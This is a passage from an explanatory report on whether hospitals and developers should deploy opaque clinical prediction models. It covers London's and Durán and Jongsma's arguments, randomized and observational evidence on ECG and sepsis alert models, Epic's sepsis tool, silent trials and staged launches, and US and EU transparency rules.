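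Complexity is a greater obstacle if the patient believes the model has misjudged her particular combination of illnesses, because she would then need someone to test the model on similar patients or on altered versions of her record. Disclosure may not be enough even for a simpler complaint, since the liver scheme went ahead with the five-year limit. Patients also need someone who must consider their objections and can change the decision.

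## What is the case for deploying a model nobody understands?

Defenders of opaque models argue that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain, and that a model should be judged by testing whether patients do better with it. They add that refusing an accurate model can also lead to deaths, because some patients it would have identified will go untreated. Most models in use have not passed such a test, but one large randomized trial found that an opaque model reduced deaths.

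### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), called it "potentially lethal hubris" to keep neglecting highly accurate decision tools. He cited psychologists such as Paul Meehl, who had argued for decades that simple algorithms often beat clinicians at particular diagnostic and predictive tasks. That research supports using algorithms over unaided judgement, but the algorithms Meehl studied were relatively simple, so it gives no reason to prefer opaque ones.

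London began his 2019 argument about opacity with the reason people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate their effects. In such a field, a good explanation is strong evidence that the expert is right.

London argues that doctors rarely know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. When doctors have a theory, it is often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped one trial of high-dose vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took the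 supplements were dying more often.

Doctors' judgement is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses draws on patterns from experience, and she may not be able to say which ones or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

London concludes that in medicine, careful testing is usually better evidence than an explanation of why something should work. If an opaque model predicts better than a readable one, choosing the readable one puts patients at risk unless that model benefits them in some other way. But he would require developers to test an opaque model on several datasets and then in prospective trials against standard care. Regulators would have to restrict it to the tasks on which it passed these tests, much as they specify what a drug is for, and hospitals would have to keep checking it.

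The comparison with drugs has a weak point. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's predictions depend on how each hospital records data and treats patients. The developer can also change the model at any time.

### London's answer to the asthma case

The pneumonia models were accurate on their test patients, but the asthma pattern could still have led doctors to send the wrong people home. London takes this as a reason to test each use of a model separately, rather than to require interpretable models. He argues that such a model is correct about who dies under standard care, so a hospital could use it to find patients who do badly despite that care and might benefit from more. Using it to decide who is safe at home would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that.

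This answer is good but incomplete. Under London's rule, no hospital could have used the network to send patients home on the basis of a test on inpatients. He also points out that every patient's outcome in the data reflects treatment. So a doctor who corrects only the asthma weight in a readable model may leave it wrong about other patients. He is less convincing when he says that, with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. It could learn this only from asthma patients who had gone without such care, and there may have been very few.

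To follow London's rule, a developer also has to notice when a test does not match the intended use. The pneumonia researchers stated their assumption about home treatment openly, but they had no reason to doubt it for asthma patients until they read the learned rule. Without that rule, they might have gone on to the planned clinical trial, and some asthma patients might have died in it before anyone found the error. This is a reason to inspect a model before testing it on patients. London could accept this, since he objects to inspection only when it means giving up accuracy.

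### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe a prediction she cannot check. Their answer is "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor may trust the next dose it calculates without knowing how it did so. They list four signs that a program is reliable:

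- its output agrees with known solutions and real-world data
- its results do not depend on some poor simplification in the model
- it has a record of successful use
- experts in the field endorse it

Durán and Jongsma argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. Suppose a second program explains a skin-cancer classifier by pointing to the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor now has to trust that the second program describes the first one correctly, and the second may be just as opaque. This objection to post hoc explanations is fair, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but the comparisons on tabular data described earlier give that little support.

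They are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They present computational reliabilism as a view that does not require it, but later say that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, to establish that an algorithm is reliable.

The main difficulty is deciding which patients "most of the time" refers to. In the earlier example of a disease with a rare form, the model caught 90% of all cases but only a third of the rare ones. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because any single result belongs to several classes of results, each with its own success rate. A patient with the rare form needs the success rate for that form, but nobody can calculate it without thinking to check that form separately. Experts might think of it, as the pneumonia doctors recognised the danger in the asthma rule, but those doctors could read the rule, and an opaque model doesn't give experts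 one to read.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a trustworthy prediction settles what a doctor should do. They give the example of a premature baby with a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients, and they want programs to rank several suitable treatments instead of recommending one.

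### Evidence-based medicine without explanations

McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021), in *Believing in black boxes*, argue that doctors can practise evidence-based medicine with models nobody can explain. They note that the same worries about explanation apply to many well-tested treatments and to doctors' own judgement. They think explanations are valuable only as a means to things such as better performance and trust, and would rather researchers developed sound methods for testing models.

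Blackman and Veerapen reach a similar conclusion by going through the steps of evidence-based medicine. A doctor asks a clinical question, looks for evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the result. She can appraise how an opaque model was developed and tested, much as she would appraise a trial of a treatment.

Applying the evidence to a particular patient is harder. Comparing the patient with the people in the training data would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the pneumonia data included plenty of people with asthma. A doctor would also have needed to know how hospitals had treated those patients.

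A practical objection is that the evidence McCoy and colleagues want is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three measured what happened to patients when hospitals used the alerts. Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) that none of the 88 published randomized trials of medical AI had been designed mainly to test whether it reduced deaths.

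*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the reasoning of London and of Durán and Jongsma as a consistency argument that medicine should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other interventions. By those standards, a hospital can cite lithium to defend an opaque model only if somebody has tested the model about as thoroughly as lithium.

### Randomized trials

The strongest evidence for an opaque model comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. Their deep-learning model estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model is opaque both because it is complex and because its weights are proprietary, although the researchers published their training code.

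The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. The researchers assigned patients at random. In the intervention group, doctors received a warning if a patient's score was above the 95th percentile for the wider population. About 10% of emergency and hospital patients score that high.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from almost no benefit to about 13 fewer deaths. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care if their doctors got the warnings.

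It is not fully clear how the warnings saved lives, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism needs further study. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If each group had about 800 such patients, that is roughly 2 deaths against 19, or 17 fewer. But the intervention group as a whole had about 56 fewer deaths, so most of the deaths prevented were probably not from heart problems. In the control group, high scores also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so the model may be detecting general ill health. The model may therefore be an example of what London describes, an intervention that works before anyone can explain why.

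The developers ran this trial, and 13 of the authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the model. A trial by an independent team would be more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomized trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its main result.

A similar trial found no effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomized trial of an alert for hearts that pump weakly. The death rate was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17% of patients in both groups. Deaths and ultrasounds were both secondary outcomes. An alert may also help doctors diagnose a condition without reducing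 deaths.

The randomized evidence on sepsis models is thinner. In a trial at one centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite a trial of another model, with only 142 patients, in which fewer patients died. They also cite a small randomized project at one hospital in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used Epic's sepsis score. So a model that ranks patients poorly might still help if it prompts useful care, although nobody has shown that this result holds elsewhere.

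### Studies without random assignment

Three larger studies of warning systems did not assign patients at random. Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two San Diego emergency departments. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, summarizes a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study in *NEJM AI* of Epic's Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals.

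| | COMPOSER | TREWS | Deterioration Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after launch | Alerts confirmed within three hours and other alerts | Before and after launch |
| Patients | 6,217 with sepsis | 6,877 with sepsis | 23,132 with high scores |
| Death rate | 9.5%, against an expected 11.4% | 3.3 points lower after prompt confirmation | 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
| Did it include patients the model missed? | Yes | No | No |

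More than half of COMPOSER's reported benefit comes from a projection. The death rate among sepsis patients fell from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% after it, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers report a drop of 1.9 points because their statistical model predicted that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. Some rise was plausible, because the launch was in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The researchers estimate that COMPOSER saved 22 lives in five months, but the observed drop alone would amount to about nine. The death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

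The alerts may also have affected who counted as a sepsis patient, since the study's definition required at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to treat milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, although they were about as ill on average as before. The study did not cover patients who had an alert but no sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Earlier tests suggest that about four in five alerts at the chosen threshold were false.

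All the patients in the TREWS comparison had alerts, so it measures the benefit of a prompt response rather than the benefit of having the system. Doctors may have responded sooner to patients with straightforward cases, who would have done better anyway. They may also have responded sooner to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit.

**Deterioration Index.** According to Rutgers Health, the share of high-risk patients seen by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the hospitals began sending automatic notifications to these teams. The system could plausibly have saved lives this way. The death rates imply that the odds of death fell by 24%, but the fall was 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, so the later patients seem to have started at somewhat lower risk. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to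 Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study "proved" the system reduced deaths. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because other things may have changed at the same time.

The hospitals also trained their staff. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they adjusted overly sensitive alerts during an earlier test. One of the study's senior authors said that the benefit came from the partnership around the algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

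The study included only patients with scores above 60, so it cannot show what happened to deteriorating patients with low scores. The seven-hospital study described earlier suggests there were many of them.

A study with a different design gives somewhat stronger evidence for the index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used data on 9,938 patients at one hospital to compare those just above an alert threshold with those just below it, who are nearly alike. The alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The result mainly applies to patients near the threshold. It may also overstate the benefit, because the alert already brought nurses and doctors together, which could have made some rapid response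 calls unnecessary without making the patient any healthier.

### How opaque are these models?

According to The Hospitalist, the Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression, so it is opaque mainly because Epic keeps the formula private. If the index saves lives, it would presumably save as many if Epic published the formula. The study is therefore evidence for using warning systems, but not for using a model too complex to understand.

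COMPOSER is a neural network, but nurses saw the main factors behind each alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes TREWS as based on a random forest. Its founder, Suchi Saria, told Healthcare Brew, in *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, that the system summarizes why it has flagged a patient. Both systems give post hoc explanations, and neither study tested whether staff would have responded as well without them. The ECG model is the best test of London's view because it is complex and reads a waveform, and interpretable models are much harder to build for waveforms.

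### The clearance of TREWS

The FDA cleared TREWS in May 2026. Healthcare Dive reports that this was a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Medical Device Network, the evidence was the *Nature Medicine* study, which also found that the system detected 82% of sepsis cases. If so, a regulator has reviewed that study, but the clearance does not add evidence from a randomized trial.

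Some published claims about TREWS go further than the five-hospital study. HealthDay (2026) reports, citing Johns Hopkins, that TREWS has reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The closest figure from the study is 18.7%, the relative difference in deaths between patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly and other patients with alerts. It does not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. The claim that the system detects sepsis two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods comes from Bayesian Health, which sells it. Saria founded the company and directs the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the system. The claims may still be true, but they are not independent findings.

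### What a trial can settle

Unlike reading a model's formula, a randomized trial can measure the model's net effect on deaths, including harm from errors that nobody has found. If a hidden flaw in the ECG model had led to deaths during the trial, those deaths would have counted against the model. The trial therefore doesn't require a guess about how likely such a flaw is, as the previous section's case against opaque models did. The Taiwanese result implies about 70 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients, with a plausible range from 4 to about 130, after subtracting any deaths the model caused.

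But the figure is an average, and it can hide harm to a small group. Suppose each half of the ECG trial included 160 patients with an illness the model fails to recognise. If doctors took the lack of a warning as reassurance, and this doubled the deaths in that group from 7 to 14, the trial's overall result would still have been 56 fewer deaths. Even if the researchers had looked at these patients separately, a difference of seven deaths could easily have been due to chance.

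A successful trial of an alert also does not show that a hospital can safely use the same model to withhold care. In all of these studies, a high score led to extra attention, and a patient with a wrongly low score was still supposed to get usual care. The pneumonia network's low scores, by contrast, could have led doctors to send patients home.

A model that works in one hospital may not work in another. COMPOSER's results differed between two hospitals in the same city. As a safeguard, it labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data look too unlike its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* reports that COMPOSER raised about 78% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network in another hospital's emergency department. But the safeguard would not have caught the asthma error, because the pneumonia data contained many asthma patients,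 so they would not have looked unfamiliar.

Updates cause a similar problem. A trial tests one version of a model, but the developer may later retrain it or change its threshold. Boussina and colleagues monitor COMPOSER's inputs and accuracy and plan to retrain it if its performance drops too far. This plan is sensible, but a model retrained on patients its alerts have helped may learn to rate such patients as safe. Repeating a trial after every update is rarely practical, since the ECG trial needed almost 16,000 patients and even then its confidence interval barely excluded no effect.

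### What refusal costs

About 343 patients in the ECG trial's control group died within 90 days, and about 56 of them might have lived if their doctors had received the model's warnings. Nobody can identify those 56 patients, whereas a death caused by a model's error can sometimes be identified afterwards. Hospitals may therefore find it easier to overlook the harm done by refusing to use a model.

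In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin said that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given clearly ill patients intensive care anyway. If that is right, not deploying the model would mainly harm the patients doctors are likely to miss.

The pneumonia team's refusal may have harmed some patients too. The 2005 network would have admitted a few patients whom doctors treated at home and who then died or became dangerously ill. Admission might not have helped them, but a full account of the decision has to include such patients as well as the asthma patients whom the network might have sent home.

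The harm from refusing an opaque model depends on the alternative. If a hospital can use a readable model that is nearly as accurate, it loses only that small difference in accuracy. The stroke models described earlier were almost equally accurate. Refusing the ECG model could do much more harm, because nobody has shown that a readable model would save as many lives. The trial compared the ECG model's warnings with usual care, so it cannot show how much of the benefit a simpler score would have provided.

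## Who decides whether a model is deployed, and what should developers do?

The developer decides whether to offer a clinical prediction model, and the hospital decides whether to use it. Sometimes a regulator has to clear it first. The developer is usually in the best position to know the model's weaknesses, but a developer that sells the model also profits when hospitals use it.

### What the developer knows

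A hospital can test a model on its own patients, but it cannot see how the developer chose the training data. The pneumonia researchers knew that every patient in their records had been in hospital, and they stated the assumption they had to make as a result. A hospital that received only the finished network could not have worked out from the network's predictions that all the patients in the training data had been in hospital.

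The developer also knows what the target measures. Epic's first sepsis model learned from cases that clinicians had recognised and billed for. A customer could not have learned this from the reported AUC. According to Healthcare Innovation, Singh, who led the Michigan test, objected that clinicians miss sepsis. If they miss a case and nobody bills for it, the patient appears in the training data as free of sepsis.

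Outsiders rarely hear about the versions of a model that failed. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true AUC of 0.75, on a test set so small that chance typically shifts each score by about 0.02. If these chance errors are independent, the best version will score about 0.79. A hospital that hears only about that version will expect too much of it. The developer knows about the other 19 and could check the best version's score by testing it on new patients.

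Developers don't know about every error. The pneumonia team learned of the asthma problem from an unexpected rule and from doctors who recognised the danger. But developers are better placed than anyone else to look for errors, because they have the training data and can query the model as often as they like.

### What each party stands to gain

The pneumonia team was free to refuse to deploy its neural network because no customers were waiting for it and the team had readable models that predicted nearly as well. Researchers are not always so free. Several of the researchers behind the Taiwanese ECG trial, for example, may profit if other hospitals adopt their model.

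Epic, by contrast, made the record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation, so a customer could switch on the sepsis model inside a program it already had. Singh credited Epic with letting hospitals run other developers' models in that software, but he argued that a company that controls the platform and also builds its own models should face more scrutiny.

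The University of Michigan notes that federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. An administrator may therefore want to deploy a sepsis program even without good evidence that it finds patients early.

Payment terms can matter too, because a developer may earn more when its software wrongly rejects a request for treatment. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, AI companies review such requests and earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These programs are not clinical prediction models, and the figures don't show that the payment terms caused the errors.

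### How Epic presented its first sepsis model

Epic gave customers a confidential information sheet with accuracy figures for the model. Singh, who chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at Michigan's health system, became curious because vendors disclosed so little about their products. Singh told Contagion (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021) that the developer alone decides what such a sheet contains. Healthcare Innovation, summarizing a *Wired* report, says that Epic described the model to customers as highly accurate, although nobody had independently validated it.

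Epic's spokesperson said administrators at customer hospitals could read the formula, but they had almost no public evidence of how the model had performed elsewhere until the Michigan study appeared in 2021.

Epic defended the model by saying it had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An association at one health system is weak support for a claim about thousands of lives.

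Epic had somewhat better evidence from a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed in Healthcare IT News (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*). This is probably the small randomized project mentioned in the previous section, in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.

The company also told Contagion that the model can identify patients up to four hours before a clinician does, a figure that describes the best cases. Kamran and colleagues later found that at Michigan the model flagged only one in five sepsis patients before a clinician ordered a relevant test or treatment.

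The Michigan figures can also be used to check Epic's main argument, that the model catches patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. Of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model failed to flag, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, Healthcare Innovation reports. That leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model flagged 183 others who were treated late, so it missed about four in five of the patients it was meant to find.

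Singh did not accuse Epic of deception and wrote that people should not be "dunking" on the company. He thought the wider problem was that hundreds of companies were selling models faster than independent researchers could evaluate them.

### The 2022 redesign

The second version of Epic's sepsis model addressed two of the main criticisms. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

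*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Epic as saying that it used the old definition because Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. This is a fair explanation for the original choice, because the training data ended in 2015 and Sepsis-3 came out in 2016. But Epic released the model in 2018, two years after the new definition, and did not replace it until 2022.

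Local training suits a model whose accuracy varied so much between hospitals, but each hospital then has to check that its data are sound and choose a new threshold. A small hospital may also have few sepsis cases to train the model on. Epic told TechTarget that it already advises customers to validate and customize its models locally.

Many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after Epic released the second. Epic could have set a date for switching off the first version, but hospitals without the staff to tune the second might then have had no sepsis model. It is hard to say whether that would have been worse for patients, given how little the first version added at Michigan.

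### Steps between a finished model and its use

After a model performs well on old records, a developer and a hospital can check it in several ways before it affects care. Some of these checks would have been more likely than others to reveal the two errors examined most closely in this report.

| Step | The asthma error | Sepsis alerts that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review what the model learned | Revealed if they can see the pattern | Suspected if they see that antibiotic orders are an input |
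| External validation | Missed if other hospitals treat asthma patients the same way | Revealed if testers ignore scores from after treatment began |
| Silent trial | Revealed if someone compares scores with doctors' decisions | Revealed if someone compares alert times with doctors' first orders |
| Limited launch | Revealed, but only after patients have died | Revealed if treatment starts no sooner than before |
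| Monitoring by subgroup | Revealed if the hospital learns of deaths at home | Missed unless someone also tracks timing |

**Clinicians' review.** For each pattern in the model, doctors need to ask whether it is true of past patients and whether it would stay true if the hospital acted on it. The asthma rule passed the first test but failed the second. If the model is too complex to read, the developer can show doctors how its predictions change when one fact about a patient changes. Doctors should also see the list of inputs and the exact definition of the outcome.

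After external validation, the hospital runs a **silent trial**, in which the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. This tests the model on data as they arrive, including missing values and late laboratory results, without alerts that could change patients' outcomes. The 2021 Michigan study worked much like a silent trial because it excluded hospital stays in which the model could have sent alerts. It found that Epic's model did far worse than Epic had reported.

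A silent trial has to be large enough to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 hospital stays will include about 70 cases. If the model catches 23 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%. To estimate it to within about five percentage points, the hospital would need about 340 cases, or nearly 4,900 stays.

In a silent trial, the asthma error might show up in doctors' decisions, but it would not show up in patients' outcomes, because doctors would go on treating asthma patients as before. The hospital could list every patient whom the model rated as safe but doctors admitted or sent to intensive care, then sort the list by diagnosis. In the invented hospital described earlier, everyone on that list would have asthma. Nobody would have to suspect asthma beforehand, though someone would still have to ask why the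 doctors and the model disagreed. In the 2005 pneumonia study, researchers used a group of 132 such patients to estimate savings.

**Limited launch.** The hospital then uses the model on one ward or for a few months, with a stopping rule agreed in advance. Suppose it plans to send home 200 pneumonia patients whom the model rates as low risk, expects 1% of them to die, and agrees to stop if six die. The chance of stopping is less than 2% if the true death rate is 1%, and more than 90% if it is 5%.

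The rule works less well when the danger is confined to a small group. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have asthma and each has a 20% chance of dying at home, compared with 1% for the others. The hospital would then reach six deaths only about half the time. If it also had a separate rule to stop after two deaths among asthma patients, that rule would stop the model 93% of the time. But if the hospital applied the same rule to 20 groups of that size, there would be nearly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm with a sound model.

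These calculations assume that the hospital is willing to learn from deaths. It is safer to start by adding care for patients with high scores and leaving care unchanged for those with low scores. A hospital should consider withholding care because of a low score only after that has gone well and it has evidence about patients who went without treatment.

**Monitoring.** A model can get worse after a successful launch. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which a sepsis algorithm lost much of its predictive value as the pandemic changed who was in hospital. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests on recent patients and after every update, testing separately for each group it worries about.

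### Models that hospitals turned off

COVID-19 tested whether many hospitals could stop a model quickly. Sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 US hospitals when the pandemic began, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts, and that they need a governance process for such surges.

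Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because changes in its patients had led to spurious alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or other hospitals turned them off.

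In these cases, hospitals acted because of false alarms, which staff notice without having to look. Missed patients can also lead to changes, as they did for the care-management algorithm and the UK's liver formula, but only after somebody finds them.

### The model facts label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page model summary for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine. Its example was a neural network that predicts sepsis at Duke University Hospital. The label gives the model's output, target population, training data and test results, followed by directions for use and warnings.

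The label's warnings are unusually frank. It tells clinicians not to use the model in intensive care or at other hospitals without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there. It also states that the model is not interpretable and gives no reasons for a high score. Clinicians are advised to stop using it if staff doubt its usefulness or the data change substantially.

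An honest label for the pneumonia network would have needed a similar warning that the developers had tested it only on inpatients and that nobody should use it to send patients home without further evaluation, even though that use was the purpose of the project. Such a label can show that the evidence does not match the intended use, but it does not explain how an opaque model works and cannot list errors the developer has not found.

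### US rules: when the FDA reviews a model

Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines
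- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it

The last condition is less strict than a ban on opaque models, because the FDA does not require a formula that a person can read from start to finish. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the training data and the validation results. This applies however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also recommends giving clinicians information about the individual patient, such as which inputs were missing.

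Good documentation of the data is not enough either. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the test partly because the clinician cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer might try to supply that information with a post hoc explanation, but it would have all the weaknesses described earlier.

Whether the FDA treats the models discussed here as devices depends more on urgency than on complexity. The FDA considers a clinician facing a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for these decisions cannot meet the last condition. Its listed examples of devices include a sepsis alert and a program that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. Even a sepsis score simple enough to work out on paper would count as a device if it set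 off an alarm.

The FDA replaced the 2022 version of this guidance on January 6, 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks such software falls outside the exemption, but will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. A version issued on January 29 made only minor corrections. The guidance is not legally binding, although the statute behind it is.

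The pneumonia project's decision aid would be a borderline case today. The FDA says it will not enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, to help with planning. It would enforce them for a program that directs patients with acute back pain from an injury, who may need immediate treatment. Deciding in an emergency department whether someone with pneumonia can go home looks closer to the back pain example. If the tool were not reviewed, no regulator would check the weight it gives to asthma.

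### US rules: the disclosure list and its removal

Separate rules cover hospital record software. In 2024 the federal office for health technology issued the HTI-1 rule. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that companies did not have to include predictive tools in certified software, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

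The information came as a list of 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, how its developer had validated it and how it would be monitored. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data, and out-of-scope uses. Companies had until December 31, 2024 to comply, and they also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

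These duties are about to end. ASTP/ONC, now called ONC again, published the final version of its deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The rule removes both the source attributes and the risk management requirement on December 28. ONC had proposed deleting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and deleted only 14, but it went ahead with these two removals.

According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC cited developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information. ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. The government expects the whole rule, most of which does not concern AI, to save about $1.55 billion.

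Clinicians probably did ignore the list during a shift, but it was also meant for other readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the change, some because hospital safety and purchasing teams use the information. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Developers' reports are also a slightly odd basis for deciding whether anyone needs the information, because developers are the ones who have to disclose it.

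Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence agreements and notes that ONC does not assume developers will pass their savings on to customers. A large health system can probably insist on disclosure, but a small independent hospital may have to accept the standard terms and is also less likely to test its models.

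The list applied for only two years, so there is little evidence of how well it worked. It came too late for Epic's first sepsis model. An accurate account of what that model was trained to predict and how it was validated might have alerted a hospital to the problem years before the Michigan study.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act puts more of the duty on the developer. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Like the FDA's guidance, Article 13 does not require a readable formula.

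High-risk systems include those that triage patients in emergency care, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The act's duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses it lists directly, such as triage, and from August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. European medical device law applies in the meantime.

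### Should developers refuse, disclose or defer?

People who accept that a model may contain hidden errors still disagree about who should act on that possibility. The pneumonia team thought that a developer in doubt should refuse to deploy the model. The American Hospital Association's position fits a second view, that developers should disclose what they know and let hospitals decide. In its reasons for HTI-5, ONC leans towards a third view, that regulators should judge whether a model is safe.

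Refusing to deploy the pneumonia network worked well because the team lost little accuracy by using a readable model instead. The same policy would have kept the Taiwanese ECG model, which reduced deaths, out of use. It can also be better to refuse one use of a model than to refuse the model entirely. A hospital could still have used the pneumonia network as London suggested, to find patients who needed more care.

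A bigger weakness of requiring developers to refuse only when they are in doubt is that it favours those who avoid looking for problems. There is no sign that Epic doubted its first sepsis model, whose results looked respectable by Epic's own definition. Developers also need a duty to look for problems, which for a sepsis model would include testing it on scores from before doctors had acted.

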